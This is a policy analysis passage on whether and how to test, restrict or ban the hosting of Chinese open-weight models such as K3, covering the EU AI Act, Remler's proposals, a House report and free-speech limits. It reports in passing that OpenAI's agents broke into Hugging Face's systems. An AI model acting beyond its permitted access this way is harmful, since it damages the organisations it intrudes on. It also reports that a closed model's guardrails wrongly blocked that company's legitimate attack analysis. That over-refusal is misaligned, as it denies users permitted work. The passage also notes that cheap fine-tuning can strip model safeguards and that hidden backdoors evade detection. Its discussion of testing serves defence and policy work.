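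Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act sets no pass mark for the tests.

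K3 is probably above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 104 billion active parameters reaches the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, and Moonshot had already trained the smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion. Even if K3 is below the threshold, its licence would probably disqualify it from the open-source exemption, because the guidelines don't treat a licence as open if large commercial users need a separate agreement.

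A host that alters a model can become a provider, with duties limited to the change it made. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original, which few hosts will reach. Fine-tuning K3 on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a five-thousandth of the threshold for a model trained with 10²⁵. But much smaller jobs can remove a model's refusals. Quantizing a model usually involves no further training, so a host would have no duties under this test even if its quantized copy refused less often than the original.

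Separate rules apply to AI systems, meaning finished products built on models. A company takes over the provider's duties for a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, if it puts its own name on the system or substantially changes it. This rule affects the host's customers more than the host.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either through the model's public service or with deeper technical access, including access to source code. The Commission can require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

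These powers work well against a company with offices and customers in Europe, but less well against a foreign developer that has already published its weights and earns little there. The Commission's practical option would be to ask cloud companies to stop hosting the model. But the Act's powers over general-purpose models are aimed at providers, so a cloud company that refused could reasonably argue that it had not broken any article of the Act.

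### From a testing guideline to a hosting ban

The American proposal closest to a host-side test is in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remler, the former State Department official who saw CAISI's early tests of R1, recommends that NIST write guidelines for American companies that host or distribute models from "foreign adversary" developers. Hosts would test each model for jailbreaks, hidden instructions, backdoors, weak guardrails and ideological bias, and publish the results before hosting it.

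The guidelines would be voluntary and set no pass mark, so a host could publish bad results and still sell the model, much as Microsoft sold R1-0528 with a warning. But buyers could compare results from every host that followed the guidelines. Remler argues that this coordination would help hosts, because they would lose more trust by becoming a channel for spies or saboteurs than by offering fewer models.

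The listed tests are sensible, but some are more reliable than others. Any competent host can measure how well a model resists jailbreaks and hijacking. Finding a well-hidden backdoor in a model's weights can't yet be guaranteed, so a published "no backdoors found" could reassure customers more than it should. Remler leaves hacking and weapons tests mainly to the government. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and Congress to give CAISI $10 million to $20 million a year for this work. The 72-hour deadline would have been a problem with K3, because Moonshot withheld the weights for eleven days after launch.

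In August, Remler extended the idea in Just Security, proposing how the standard could become binding. It would cover any model, American or foreign, though he expects no current Chinese model would come close to passing. Cloud companies and large buyers would adopt it voluntarily at first. Federal contracts would later require it, as happened with SP 800-171, a NIST guideline on protecting sensitive government information that is now a condition of defence contracts. This requirement would bind the hyperscalers, which all want federal contracts, but an inference platform that sells only to start-ups could ignore it.

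The last step would be to ban hosting. Under its Information and Communications Technology and Services programme (ICTS), the Commerce Department can restrict technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control. Remler thinks the department could use this power to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or passing requests to services in China, which would also affect routers. He cites two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. In January 2025 it banned certain technology for internet-connected cars when any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction supplied it.

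The precedents are a poor fit for an approach that starts with testing. Commerce banned Kaspersky's antivirus because it found that Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services, which made the software too risky however well it performed. If the same reasoning applies to Moonshot, K3 should be rejected even with perfect test scores. A rule based on how K3 behaves should also reject any American model with the same scores. Remler tries to combine the two approaches by using test results to decide which models, developers and uses a category ban would cover. That could work, but Commerce would have to say what a Chinese developer could do to get a model accepted.

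A ban is also meant to prevent a different kind of harm from the guidelines. The guidelines protect a host's own customers, who may not know that an agent running on the model is easy to hijack. Remler concedes that running a Chinese model on American machines sends no data to China, and that no ban can recall weights people have already downloaded. He opposes an immediate ban, partly because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

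### One test for every model

Remler's opponents would test models regardless of their country of origin. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass tests covering hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before it can enter the American market. The government could withdraw a model if a later test found a flaw that the first had missed.

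According to the article, Chinese models have already helped American defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's guardrails misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines. A ban on Chinese models would have removed that option, which a neutral test might have preserved.

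The article argues that Anthropic should take any complaint that Moonshot copied its work to the International Trade Commission, which can already keep infringing products out of the United States. Using national security powers instead would favour one company in a commercial dispute. The article adds that China could not fairly complain about a test, since China makes foreign developers pass its own test before they offer models to the Chinese public.

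It is less clear who would do the testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. The article ultimately favours a neutral international agency whose results every government would accept, and suggests inviting China to help design it.

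Auditors would solve the shortage of testing capacity for the most capable models. If ten auditors each matched CAISI's pace of about two models a month, they could test 240 a year, which is plenty for those models but not for a hub with millions. CAISI would still have to check the auditors' work, and the law would have to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor. Hosts with their own models would also have a conflict of interest if they joined an industry body that judges their rivals.

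The article overstates how close the government is to agreeing with industry on testing before release. The executive order of June 2026 expressly ruled out using its testing programme to create a mandatory licence. The proposal also includes little on hijacking, which is the bigger worry for ordinary companies.

The article also doesn't specify who would keep a failed model off the market. For an open model from a Beijing developer such as Moonshot, the duty would fall on American hosts and hubs, which would have to refuse any capable model that hadn't passed. They would treat a model that was never submitted the same as one that failed. That would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, but hosts would need a quick way to tell which untested models are capable enough to need a pass.

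### The House chairmen's report

In a November report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, the Republican chairmen of two House committees compared these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that a model could be harder to remove because people can download it once, rename it and build it into other products.

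The report makes 12 recommendations, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. The chairmen want Chinese-developed models barred from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for recording where models come from, a "bill of materials" listing the AI components in a product, regular evaluation of Chinese models, and an American programme to build open alternatives.

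This plan would ban federal contractors from using any Chinese model, even one that passed every test in the evaluation, and the ban would not cover American models, whatever their results. In July the chairmen had called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The November ban is tailored to particular settings, but it covers every Chinese model used in them.

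The bill of materials is the most useful recommendation for hosts, because it would show which model another model was built on, even when the name doesn't. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the public learned Cursor had built Composer 2 on a Kimi model only after an independent developer worked it out. A host would need this record to test every product descended from K3. An insurer that had decided not to use K3 would also need it to make sure that none of its suppliers did.

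For most companies, the comparison with Huawei is weaker than it looks. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately, as Bot Mutiny also reports. Switching a hosted model often means changing an address and repeating some tests, rather than replacing equipment on phone masts.

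The Trump administration was considering a milder plan, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Companies such as Airbnb would have to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan was meant to discourage use of the models without new restrictions, and it was unclear whether it had much support. Remler had already dismissed such labels as meaningless unless the public could also see how the models performed in tests. Customers who read that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen would still not know whether someone could hijack the company's support agent.

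### Where the proposals leak

| Proposal | Who tests | Which models | After a failure | Main way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Lines* guidelines | the host | from "foreign adversary" developers | the host publishes the result and may still sell | hosts that ignore the guidelines |
| Remler's final step | government and hosts | those Commerce names | American firms may not host it | foreign hosts, private copies |
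| One test for every model | an industry body, auditors or an international agency | all sufficiently capable ones | no access to the American market | foreign hosts, private copies |
| House chairmen | federal agencies, but the ban doesn't depend on the result | Chinese-developed | barred either way from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | undisclosed or renamed models |

The chairmen's ban applies to the customer's use of a model, so a defence contractor would break it by running K3 on Azure, on a foreign cloud or on its own hardware. This makes the ban much better than a rule on hosts at keeping a risky model out of government systems. It does nothing about people who want the model for crime, because they aren't seeking federal contracts.

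Some of the chairmen's own examples involve that second danger. They describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They add that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, for a few thousand dollars. Barring American contractors from using DeepSeek would not have protected the South Korean banks, and barring American clouds from hosting it probably wouldn't have either, because the weights were already public.

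### Free speech

None of these proposals deals with free speech at any length, although a hosting ban would almost certainly be challenged in court. Remler says only that restrictions based on test results would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. That is probably right, but it depends on what the tests measure.

The ICTS programme is vulnerable because it rests on an emergency-powers law that doesn't let the president restrict the import or export of "informational materials". In 2020 the first Trump administration used the same law to order app stores and hosting companies to drop TikTok, and two federal judges blocked the order, largely because of that exception. Whether model weights count as informational materials is unsettled. The question arose much less directly with Kaspersky's antivirus software and connected-car parts.

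In 2024, Congress passed a law barring app stores and internet hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risk that China could collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users. It did not decide whether the fear of Chinese propaganda would have been enough to justify the law. The concern about data collection mostly does not apply to open models run on American machines, because the developer never sees the prompts.

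That raises a problem for Remler's test for ideological bias. CAISI has found that Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, and customers may well want to know this before they use one in a search engine. But a legal duty to refuse a model because of its opinions would be much harder to defend. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The Court found that Americans had a right to receive it without first telling the government that they wanted it.

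A test of whether a model can break into a network is legally safer because it concerns what the model can do, not which views it expresses. The government also has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, so the chairmen's limits on federal contract work should be easier to defend than a ban on hosting. A guideline that includes the bias test raises few legal problems as long as it stays voluntary. On Remler's path, the standard would become a condition for hosting, and the bias test would first have to be removed or turned into a disclosure with no penalty attached.
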